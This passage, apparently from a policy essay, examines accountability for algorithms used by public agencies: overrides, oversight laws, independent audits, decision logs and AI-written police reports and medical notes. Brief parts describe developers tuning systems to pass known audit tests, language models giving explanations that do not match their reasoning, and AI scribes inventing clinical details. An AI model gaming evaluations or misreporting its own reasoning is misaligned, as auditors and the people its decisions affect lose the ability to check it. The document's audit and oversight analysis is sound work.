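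This is a strong argument for improving the model, but a weaker one for taking away the officer's discretion in the meantime. A dispatcher who hears slow, gasping breaths on an emergency call is using a systematic cue, but software that works only from a transcript cannot use it. A developer could add a program that analyses the sound, but collecting recordings, testing the program and installing it might take a year, during which people will still have heart attacks. Some experts also recognise danger without being able to say which cues they used, so a developer would not know what to add.

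Both of Santoro's examples are hypothetical, and he offers no data on how designing limits in advance compares with letting staff override results. In the EU, his approach could supplement the power to override but not replace it, because the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to provide that power.

### What judging by results requires

Judging a system by its results requires a result that can be measured. The early studies used outcomes that could be checked, such as whether a prisoner broke parole or what grades a student had at the end of the year. No comparable fact shows whether a prison sentence was just, and many hazard ratings are never clearly tested either.

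The system also has to decide enough similar cases for people to measure its accuracy. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic can check a formula after a few hundred cases by having a trainee or clerk tally hits and misses. That is reasonable for common outcomes. If a formula is right 70% of the time, 300 cases will show its accuracy to within about five percentage points. But if only one hazard report in 100 describes a real danger, as in the earlier example, 300 reports will include about three real dangers, too few to tell whether the system misses a tenth of all dangers or a third.

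Dividing the cases into groups leaves even fewer in each. Grove and Meehl note that ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 possible combinations. Even with 10,000 cases, each combination would have fewer than ten on average, and some would have none. A system can therefore have an excellent overall record and still do badly for an unusual group of people without anyone noticing.

Somebody also has to act on the measurements. Kahneman says in the McKinsey Quarterly interview that many organisations have information showing a noise problem but don't want to look at it, partly because it makes people look bad. A biased formula could embarrass its owners too. Ignoring evidence of bias is more dangerous when staff can't override the formula, because a fault that one assessor might have corrected for one client will affect every similar client until somebody changes the formula.

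Good measurement would not answer every objection. Sibony and Sunstein accept that replacing a person with an algorithm can violate the expectation of a fair hearing before a qualified human.

### The professor with a broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for allowing overrides. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. A researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast. The formula omits broken legs because they are too rare to be worth including, but following it in this case would be absurd. Each such fact is rare, but there are so many different ones that together they may affect a sizeable number of people.

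Grove and Meehl nevertheless think experts see broken legs too often. When an expert and a formula predict the same thing, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. Suppose they make yes-or-no predictions in 100 cases and disagree in 20. If the formula is right in 70 cases overall and the expert in 60, the formula was right in 15 of the 20 disagreements and the expert in five.

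Allowing some overrides could still be better than forbidding them. If four of the expert's five successes were real broken-leg cases, an expert who overrode the formula only in those four would raise the formula's total from 70 to 74. Grove and Meehl accept this possibility and recommend a high threshold for overriding. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether experts could keep to one.

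The broken leg is a convincing reason to override a prediction because anyone can verify the cast, and everybody knows that a man in a hip cast stays at home. Most reasons for overriding a prediction about human behaviour are weaker on both counts, but the daughter's move abroad in the earlier home-care case is nearly as strong. The assessor can ask to see a plane ticket or a new employment contract, and a daughter in another country can't help her mother out of bed. An assessor's feeling that an applicant "won't cope" is harder to verify and less certain in its consequences, so it would work better as one of the ratings in the formula. An agency could allow overrides only for facts that staff can document, and later count how often those overrides proved right. It could not list all the permitted facts in advance, because the most important ones here are those nobody thought to put on the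 form.

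## The case for independent audit of the whole system

An agency that counts how often its staff were right to override the system is auditing itself. Supporters of independent audit want an outsider to do the counting and to examine the whole system, including its rules, data, results and the people who work with it. This is partly because they doubt that a person overseeing individual decisions can do what the law expects.

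### Doubts about the overseer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment a system produces a result, which leaves out analysts who study results over months. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven say human involvement must be "meaningful".

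Green thinks all three approaches fail. A rule about "solely" automated decisions is easy to escape with a token signature, and it changes nothing in courts and child welfare, where a person usually makes the final decision anyway. Discretion helps only if people can tell a system's good results from its bad ones, and he reads most of the research as showing that they can't. None of the documents that ask for "meaningful" involvement defines it precisely. Several suggest explaining the system's results to overseers, but he cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. He also mentions contrary evidence from one evaluation, in which Allegheny County staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

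Green's second criticism is that requiring an overseer makes a bad system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use them if they may not change any.

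Green also thinks that the requirement shifts blame from those who adopt a system to those who use it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they decided to put such a system into use.

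He proposes to replace human oversight, as the main safeguard, with a process in two stages. In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions must justify it in a written report. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, he would ban outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous tests support the algorithm:

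| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Well-tested algorithm | Leave it mainly or wholly to the algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Poorly tested algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use the system. In the second stage of his proposal, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body accepts or rejects it. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval to use surveillance technology since 2018.

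Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the system. But he asks for experiments showing that human overseers catch errors, and offers none showing that a city council would. A council's vote could lend legitimacy to a flawed system just as a clerk's signature can. The council would also rely on a report by the agency that wants to buy the system. An independent audit would give the council a second source of facts.

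### An audit in eight steps

An audit of the hazard-report system in the earlier example, which sorts 10,000 reports into dangerous and safe, could go like this:

1. **Find the system.** The auditor learns that the agency uses software to rate reports, and what follows from a rating.
2. **Fix the criteria.** Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down what would count as a failure, such as missing more than 10% of real dangers in any district.
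3. **Obtain access.** The agency and the supplier hand over whatever the criteria require.
4. **Draw a sample.** The auditor, not the agency, picks reports at random, including enough unflagged ones to find some of the missed hazards.
5. **Establish ground truth.** Inspectors visit the sites without knowing how the system classed them.
6. **Compare error rates.** The auditor sets the system's classes against the inspectors' findings, for each group that the criteria name.
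7. **Report.** The auditor writes up the method, the findings and anything that remained out of reach.
8. **Verify the repair.** After the supplier changes the system, the auditor tests it on new cases, because a supplier can make it pass the old ones without curing the fault.

It matters most that auditors set their criteria before they see the results. Suppose an auditor compares 20 separate groups with the average, and treats a gap as real if chance alone would produce it less than one time in 20. Even if the system works equally well for everyone, the auditor has about a 64% chance of finding at least one such gap (1 − 0.95²⁰). An agency could then fairly dismiss a true finding as luck. Findings are harder to dismiss if the auditor names the groups in advance and sets a stricter threshold when there are many of them.

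### California's search for its own systems

Even finding the system to audit can be hard, as it was for California's government. A 2023 state law requires an annual list of every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop or plan to buy. The first list was empty. The second, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (June 2026), names six systems in use. Three rate prisoners and parolees, two check for cheating by university students, and one checks unemployment claims for fraud.

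Agencies had been using some of these systems for years. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), the prison department has used COMPAS for at least a decade. The employment department had a fraud-detection system in 2020 that paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year.

In California, each agency decides for itself whether a system meets the legal definition of high-risk. The California Department of Technology surveyed 182 agencies, received 175 replies and interviewed the agencies that reported a system. Six of those agencies then withdrew seven systems, with the department's agreement. The withdrawals look mostly reasonable. One was a science museum's system whose automated features were switched off, and two were tools for transport research. But the department describes no such interviews with the roughly 165 agencies that had reported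 no systems, so it was much better placed to find systems wrongly listed than systems wrongly left off. The Federation of American Scientists treats California as a cautionary example and argues that inventories work only with technical talent and focused implementation.

Even an incomplete list gives an auditor somewhere to start. The entries for the two cheating detectors include no mention of accuracy measurements or bias audits, even though the university system notes that outside studies of AI-writing detection found false positives, especially for non-native English speakers.

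Another entry describes a score that predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. Prisoners with the highest score cannot join the state's community re-entry programmes. Nobody in the prison department can override an automated score, so a prisoner who disputes one has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record to have that record corrected.

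### What each level of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish kinds of access by what an auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor can only feed in inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access opens up the model itself, including its weights, the numbers that it learned in training. "Outside-the-box" access, their own term, covers what surrounds the model, such as source code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results. For a public agency's system, a slightly different division is more practical:

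| Access | What the auditor can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit invented reports and change one detail at a time | Why the result changes, and how the system treats real reports |
| Data and logs | Compare real decisions with the facts, group by group | Faults in kinds of case that have not come up yet |
| Code and model internals | Search systematically for failures and trace them to a component | What staff do with the results |
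| The people who run it | Learn how staff enter reports and which flags they ignore | Whatever the staff don't know or won't admit |

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why auditors need access to more than a system's outputs. A limited number of tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out. An auditor who sees only the final output can't examine the system's parts separately, and so wouldn't notice a filter that discards some reports before the model reads them. Asking a language model to explain its answer is little help, because the explanation tends not to match how the model reached that answer.

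White-box access speeds up the search for failures because the auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the result, and follow the changes that lead towards an error instead of guessing. It can also give stronger reassurance that a failure is absent. For example, an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics might find no pandering in a sample of its answers. Access to the internals lets the auditor also test whether the model represents a user's politics at all. If the auditor finds no such representation, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to users' politics. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly in this way.

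*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it yields evidence about the actual system, works the same way whatever the system's internal design, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. Neither paper claims that outputs always suffice. They differ mainly over whether stronger access should be the normal arrangement or an exception that somebody has to justify.

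How much access an auditor needs probably depends on the system. Casper and colleagues write largely about the most advanced AI models, in which a harmful ability may stay hidden until someone finds the right prompt. The weights of a scoring formula with 20 factors fit on one page, and an auditor more often lacks a reliable record of what happened to the people it scored. With such a record, outsiders can learn a lot. *Algorithmic Accountability and Continuous Audit in High-Risk Public AI Systems* (2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, recounts how journalists at ProPublica studied more than 7,000 defendants in Florida and found that COMPAS made different kinds of error for Black and white defendants. They did this without the formula, which the company kept secret.

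### Two districts with the same accuracy

Suppose that the 10,000 hazard reports come from two districts of one city. The auditor has established which reports described a real danger.

| | North | South | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Real dangers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Hazards caught | 58 | 32 | 90 |
| Missed hazards | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| False alarms | 301 | 194 | 495 |
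| Correctly left alone | 5,639 | 3,766 | 9,405 |
| Accuracy | 94.95% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| Share of dangers missed | 3.3% | 20% | 10% |

Accuracy is the number of correct results divided by the number of reports. It is (58 + 5,639) ÷ 6,000 in North and (32 + 3,766) ÷ 4,000 in South, both 94.95%. The share of dangers missed is 2 ÷ 60 (about 3.3%) in North and 8 ÷ 40 (20%) in South. The system is therefore six times as likely to dismiss a report of a real danger in South as one in North.

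The difference barely affects accuracy. If the system missed dangers in South at North's rate, it would miss one or two there instead of eight. The six or seven extra errors are less than 0.2% of South's reports, and South's slightly lower rate of false alarms (4.9% against 5.1% in North) offsets them.

The gap could still be due to chance. If the ten missed hazards had fallen at random among the 100 real dangers, the probability of at least eight being in South would be slightly under 1%. That is strong enough evidence to act on if the auditor had planned to compare these two districts. With a quarter as many reports, there would be only two or three missed hazards in the whole city, and no split between the districts would be strong evidence.

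Whether the system passes here depends on the criterion. If the contract requires at least 94% accuracy in every district, the system passes. It also passes, though only just, if the limit is 10% of dangers missed across the city. It fails if the same limit applies to each district. A supplier that can choose among these measures can therefore determine whether its system passes without falsifying any figures.

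The figures don't show what causes the gap, and the right fix depends on the cause. Perhaps the developer trained the model mostly on reports from North, in which case it needs better training data. Or perhaps people in South tend to phone, and a clerk types a short summary that leaves out details the model relies on. Retraining would do little to fix that, but a better form for the clerks might help. An auditor with the training data could check the first explanation. The quickest way to check the second would be to spend a morning with the clerks.

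### Who pays, who chooses the auditor and who may publish

Outside auditors face other difficulties besides access. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) identify five general limitations of algorithmic audits, which Casper and colleagues list as scope, independence, access, professionalism, and public disclosure of methods and results. A new Californian law, AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, addresses auditors' professionalism and part of their independence. Newsom also signed a companion bill, SB 813, which according to CIO Dive establishes how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law.

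AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out "covered" audits, which assess the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors must describe their procedures, follow recognised standards where these exist and keep their evidence for at least ten years. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register. The law regulates audits but does not itself require anyone to have one.

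Its rules on independence mostly concern conflicts of interest. An auditor may not:

- have an interest or relationship likely to impair its independence
- evaluate its own work
- assign somebody who, in the past 12 months, worked for the audited body on the thing being audited

Auditors may not seek a job with the audited body while they are auditing it. Earlier drafts would also have banned them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that ban, so an auditor can sign a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards.

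The ban on evaluating one's own work matters in practice. California's prison department cites a University of California, Irvine, study of how the department's reoffending score was developed, and the same university revalidated the scoring program. The university may well have done both jobs properly, but a researcher who finds a serious flaw in a colleague's instrument is in a more awkward position than an outsider would be.

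AB 1405 leaves in place the main sources of auditors' dependence on the bodies they audit. The audited body can choose and pay its auditor, since the law states that reasonable payment is not by itself a conflict of interest. An auditor who wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to be lenient. The auditor gives the report to the audited body, and the law requires neither of them to publish it. This weakens one of the law's better provisions, which requires auditors to state any material gaps in their evidence or access. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without that information, but the people whose cases the system decides may never see it.

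In the most independent arrangement in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, another party appoints and pays the auditor. The law doesn't require this, but it would not be unusual for public agencies. California's State Auditor answers to neither the prison department nor its suppliers and publishes critical reports on state programmes, including one on prison rehabilitation that the inventory cites. A legislature could give such an office the staff to examine algorithms, or let it appoint private auditors and bill the agencies. Either would take more political effort than a register, because agencies would lose control over who examines them and who reads the result.

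### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Establishing the ground truth usually takes the most work in an audit. If inspecting a site takes four hours, checking 600 hazard reports takes 2,400 hours, nearly five times as long as reviewing all 10,000 at a desk for three minutes each. But a three-minute desk review won't reveal whether a wall is about to collapse. An audit can also lead to one fix to the system that protects everyone who reports a danger later. Agencies that buy the same product could share the cost of examining the model, though each would still have to examine its own data and staff. Even then, a small town could not afford a full audit of every program it uses. Full audits make sense mainly where mistakes are serious and the system will make many similar decisions.

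Suppliers object that auditors might leak their trade secrets. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, refused to disclose its method on these grounds, and *Algorithmic Accountability and Continuous Audit in High-Risk Public AI Systems* reports that the courts accepted the refusal. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries already manage the risk. Financial auditors work under confidentiality rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. An AI auditor could work in a secure room at the developer's premises, or run tests through a remote connection that does not allow copying. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival developers keep trying to recruit them. The remote connection is the weakest part of this reply, because some measurements that seem harmless would let an auditor reconstruct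 the model, and designing a connection that is both secure and flexible remains a research problem.

A supplier can let an auditor examine its code without making the code public. The auditor could still publish the criteria, the error rates and the list of promised repairs. An agency is most likely to secure these terms before it signs the contract, when the supplier still wants the sale.

The most troublesome objection is that audits can be gamed. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw, as Casper and colleagues warn. Black-box audit results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice only if the auditor tests the version in use and the developer can't recognise the test cases, though *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes them as guaranteed to be faithful. The best defence is to publish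 the criteria but keep the cases secret, or to draw the cases from decisions the system has already made, which nobody can improve afterwards. An agency can cheat too, for instance by having staff close awkward reports as duplicates before the system rates them. No test of the model would reveal that, which is another reason for auditors to talk to the clerks.

Even a pass that was fairly earned goes out of date when the supplier updates the model or the kinds of report change. *Algorithmic Accountability and Continuous Audit in High-Risk Public AI Systems* therefore argues for continuous audit, which monitors the system for as long as it is in use. This should catch new faults sooner, but an auditor who is in the building every week depends on the agency's goodwill and may come to adopt its views. A new auditor every two years would be more independent, but could work out what the system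 had done since the last audit only if the agency had kept complete decision logs.

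## The case for records from which each decision can be reconstructed

Two years after a decision, an auditor, a judge or the family of somebody who died waiting for an ambulance has little to go on except what people and machines recorded at the time. Supporters of reviewability therefore want a deployer to work out, before its system makes its first decision, what records a later investigator will need, and then to keep them. Good records make it possible to find a wrong decision, prove it was wrong and correct it, though they don't prevent wrong decisions.

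### Records of the whole process

Cobbe and colleagues divide automated decision-making into four stages, each with its own records:

- commissioning: what problem the system was meant to solve, what effects people expected it to have, and what the contract with the supplier says
- model building: where the data came from, how the developer cleaned them, and how it trained and tested the model
- decision-making: how the deployer set the system up, what happened in each case, and what followed from it
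- investigation: who audited the system, what they found, and what the deployer disclosed to whom

The first stage is easy to overlook. Suppose officials agree at a meeting that a home-care system should cut total hours by a tenth, and the council then buys the system. Someone who later examines only the formula will see that awards are low but not why, because the reason is in the minutes of that meeting.

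Cobbe and colleagues want deployers to record selectively, keeping records that are accurate, complete, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people likely to ask questions. They also insist on recording what staff actually do, because written procedures often differ from daily practice. For example, a manual may require assessors to read the whole file, but only a log of which pages they opened would show whether they did.

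Much technical research has tried instead to explain the model, for example by listing the factors that contributed most to a score. *Algorithmic Accountability and Continuous Audit in High-Risk Public AI Systems* points out that explanation methods applied after training only approximate how a complex model works. Even an accurate list would not justify the decision. An applicant who learns that "age" and "employment history" counted most against her still doesn't know whether the agency was allowed to consider them.

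English courts have long reviewed officials' decisions without direct access to their thinking. Officials have no general duty to give reasons. A court asks whether they considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had their facts right, and made the decision themselves rather than delegating it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can investigate most of these questions about an automated process by examining the developer's choice of factors, the training data and the inputs in the case.

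The same review describes an American system for allocating extra medical care that shows the advantage of this approach. The system used patients' past healthcare costs as a measure of how much care they needed. Black patients had faced barriers to getting care and had therefore cost less than equally ill white patients, so the system underestimated their needs. An explanation of one patient's score would have shown that past costs mattered a great deal, as the designers intended. But the mistake was to treat cost as a measure of need, and an investigator would want the document in which somebody proposed doing so.

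Explanations are more useful when nobody intended the fault. If a model has learned to treat a particular brand of telephone as a sign of low urgency, that will not appear in any minutes or design document.

### One emergency call in the log

In the earlier example, the night dispatcher hears gasping on a call that the software has placed in a low urgency class (in this service, class 1 is the most urgent). This example shows what a full decision log might contain.

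| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Call 4417, after call 4416 | Has anybody removed a call? |
| Inputs and sources | Audio recording; transcript by the speech program; location from the phone network | What did the system work from, and was it right? |
| Times | Answered 02:13:05; class proposed 02:13:40; class changed 02:13:52; ambulance assigned 02:13:53 | Was there time to intervene? |
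| Versions | Speech program 5.2; urgency model 3.1; thresholds of 4 March | Which software and settings produced the result? |
| Score and rule | 4% chance of a life-threatening emergency; below 10% means class 3 | Why this class? |
| Output | Class 3 | What would have happened without the dispatcher? |
| What the dispatcher saw | Transcript and proposed class, but not the 4% | What could the dispatcher have known? |
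| What the dispatcher did | Replayed five seconds of audio; raised the call to class 1 | Who made the final decision? |
| Reason for the override | "Slow gasping breaths in background" | Was the override justified? |
| What followed | Crew arrived 02:20 and found cardiac arrest | Was the final class right? |

If a log held only the inputs, the score and the final class, an investigator couldn't tell whether a dispatcher who left a wrong class unchanged had ignored a warning or never received one. If the dispatcher does nothing before the 20 seconds run out, the entry should also show whether they had read the transcript and agreed or were busy with another call.

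The reason for an override needs its own time stamp. A dispatcher handling a cardiac arrest has no time to type and may have to add the reason later. By then the dispatcher may know what the crew found, and a reason written with that knowledge is weaker evidence of what the dispatcher was thinking when overriding the system.

### Versions and replay

An investigator can replay the decision using the saved inputs and the same version of the software. If urgency model 3.1 again gives this transcript a score of 4%, the log is probably accurate on that point. The investigator can then add the word "gasping" to the transcript. If the score rises to 60%, the urgency model can detect the danger but the speech program left it out of the transcript. Replaying the call on the current version shows only whether the same thing would happen today.

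"Version" has to cover more than the model. If the service lowered the threshold for class 2 from 10% to 3%, the same model could put the same call in a different class. Lists of medical terms, maps and the design of the dispatcher's screen can change too.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes models that learn from each new decision. The source code and data are not enough to reproduce such a model's results, because an investigator would also need to know exactly when and in what order it processed each case. It is simpler to freeze the model between monthly updates and keep a copy of each version.

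Random choices also make decisions hard to replay. An agency might draw lots between 20 equally deserving applicants for one home-care place. Kroll and colleagues would have the program calculate all its random choices from one recorded starting number, called a seed, so that the same seed always gives the same winner. Someone outside the agency's control should help to choose the seed. Otherwise a manager could secretly repeat the draw with different seeds until a friend won. This would take 20 attempts on average, which a computer can make in less than a second.

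Rerunning a language model often fails to reproduce an earlier decision. The company that runs the model may not let customers set or save the seed that controls the random choice of words. It may also change the model, its standing instructions or the documents it searches, and eventually withdraw the old version.

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when random choice of words is switched off. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, that tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab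 put one question to an open model 1,000 times with random choice off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that other requests no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Exact replay is therefore possible for an agency that runs its own copy of a model and accepts slower processing. An agency that rents access over the internet mostly has to rely on its supplier. It should at least save the full input and output of every decision, because it may never get the same output again. It can also run a disputed case 100 times. If the model assigns the low urgency class in three of those runs, the agency knows that the error can recur, but not why it happened that night. The model's own explanation would be unreliable evidence, as it is in an audit.

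### Showing that nobody changed the record

A log is an ordinary computer file, and Kroll and colleagues warn that anyone with enough access can rewrite it to show events that never happened. Intruders regularly do this to hide their actions. The usual defence is to restrict access or to send each entry immediately to a separate machine. That works only if people trust whoever controls the second machine.

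A hash chain reduces the need for trust. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, which is in wide use, always produces 256 bits, or 64 characters in the usual notation. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. In a chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

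- h₁ = H(entry 1)
- h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
- h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

If someone later alters entry 2, h₂ and every code after it will no longer match. The ambulance service itself could still hide the change by recalculating the whole chain. To prevent that, it could send the last code of each day to its regulator. The regulator would learn nothing about any patient from those 64 characters, but could detect a change to any earlier entry.

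Kroll and colleagues propose a related tool, the cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope. An agency publishes a short code that fixes the contents without revealing them. A plain hash may not hide a short record. If the only unknown is an urgency class from 1 to 5, an outsider can hash all five possibilities and see which matches. A commitment therefore mixes in a secret random value. Anyone who later receives the record and the random value can check them against the published code.

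Cryptographic commitments can protect the decision rule as well as the record. Before anybody applies for home care, an agency could publish a commitment to its scoring formula in an official gazette. If a rejected applicant sued, the agency would have to show the formula to the court but not to the public. The court could then check the formula against the commitment to confirm that nobody had altered it since.

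An agency could still commit to gibberish, or destroy the secret value needed to open the commitment. The court would then know that something was wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court might presume the missing file was unfavorable to the agency, as American courts may when someone deliberately destroys electronic evidence.

Kroll and colleagues propose using a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the facts behind it. An agency makes separate cryptographic commitments to its rule, the applicant's data and the decision, then proves that the rule, applied to those data, gives that decision, while keeping all three secret. Kroll and colleagues admit that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. A proof for a formula with 20 factors would take far less computation than one for a large neural network.

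None of these tools can show that a record is true. If the speech program mishears a caller, as in the first emergency-call example, a hash chain will preserve the false transcript. A valid zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the urgency rule gives that transcript a low class, even though the ambulance came too late. To discover the error, somebody has to compare the transcript with independent evidence, such as the audio or what the crew found. A chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. Serial numbers expose the deletion of a call record, but not a call that a dispatcher took on a private phone.

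### What the AI Act requires deployers to keep

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems that automatically log events throughout their life. The logs must help people recognise when a system may be creating a risk or has changed substantially, and help both developer and deployer monitor it. The article specifies what the logs must contain for only one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data. Those logs must record at least when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the match.

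Developers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The developer must keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. An investigator could therefore have the documentation of a triage system's design years after the logs of how it handled individual calls were deleted.

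Six months is the minimum for keeping logs, but a period "suited to" emergency triage should arguably be much longer, because claims over a death can take years to reach a court. No court has decided this, since the duties apply only from December 2027. An ambulance service could probably comply with Article 12 without recording what its dispatchers saw. Developers and deployers have to keep only the logs under their own control, so a service that uses software on its supplier's servers may hold few of the logs itself. It needs a contract that entitles it to the rest.

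### Police reports and medical notes written by AI

AI increasingly writes records itself, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that a system makes decisions and a separate record describes them. The American company Axon sells Draft One, a program that uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report. The officer fills in marked gaps, corrects mistakes, signs a statement that the report matches their recollection, and submits the report.

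In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, found that the report-writing software Draft One did not keep its original drafts after the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words came from the software. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list the reports they had written with it. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the disclosure's wording.

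EFF is a campaigning organisation, but its main finding rests on Axon's account. A product manager said the company discarded the drafts by design because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Another Axon employee compared the program to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every draft. The comparison is weak because an officer's discarded drafts contain only the officer's words, whereas the first AI draft is the best evidence of what the software contributed. Suppose a suspect keeps saying "yeah" to show that he is listening, and the report has him agreeing with the accusation. Without the draft, no one can establish whether the software or the officer introduced the error.

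California's legislature was already considering SB 524, a bill on such reports, when EFF published its findings. The bill is now section 13663 of the California Penal Code. If AI wrote any part of an official report, the report must disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they reviewed it and that its facts are true. As long as the police agency keeps the report, it must also keep the first AI draft and a record of who used the program and which footage the program worked from.

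A defence lawyer who can obtain the first draft can compare it with the final report and the recording, and an agency can count how much its officers usually change. But the law doesn't require police to keep later drafts, the software version or its settings, so nobody could reliably regenerate the first draft from the records it does require.

The May edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists an "original AI-generated draft retention report" among the program's auditing features, so the company seems to have given up its earlier design at least in part. According to the guide, the officer can also dictate or type extra details before the program writes anything, and the system logs that the officer did so but doesn't store the details. Even with the first draft, then, if it includes the sentence "he reached towards his waistband" and nothing on the recording supports it, an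 investigator can't tell whether the model invented the movement or the officer supplied it. An officer can even generate a report entirely from such details, without any recording.

Police agencies can set Draft One to insert obvious errors that officers must remove, or to require a minimum amount of editing. These are sensible ways to make officers look at the text, but an officer can delete a planted error and still miss a plausible mistake in the next line. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, went further and refused to accept any police narrative written with AI.

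Doctors use similar software, known as AI scribes, to turn conversations with patients into medical notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province had approved 20 of these products. The province's purchasing agency gave suppliers recordings of two simulated appointments, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes.

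| Error | Products affected, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information or treatment suggestions | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one note | 17 |
| Missed such details in both notes | 6 |

Some of the invented details could badly mislead a later doctor. One note contained the words "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. A doctor who reads that next year may think that a colleague has already looked for a tumour.

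All 20 products made at least one kind of error, and all 20 were approved. The accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for the supplier's presence in Ontario, and a product could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed. The evaluators didn't watch the suppliers produce the notes. Suppliers had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

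Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not in real appointments. That is true, and two recordings are too few to show how often any product makes mistakes. The tests also date from 2024, so current versions may be better. But the agency approved the products after seeing these results, so the reply gives little reassurance about their use in practice. The remaining safeguard is the doctor's review of every note, which official guidelines call for. Doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had done this review, and the Auditor General recommends requiring them to. A doctor may well notice the wrong drug, but it is harder to notice that a remark about depression is missing, especially at the end of a day with 30 patients.

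For both kinds of record, the most useful safeguard is to keep the original recording long enough for someone to check the text against it. A signature identifies who is responsible for the text but does not make it accurate.

### When courts presume that the computer is right

In a California State Senate press release on SB 524, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association says that police narratives too often "become the default truth". The British Post Office scandal shows how much damage this can do when a computer produces the record.

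From 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Fujitsu supplied and ran it. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office demanded it from the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches. It prosecuted hundreds of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases brought by the Post Office and other prosecutors, and some went to prison.

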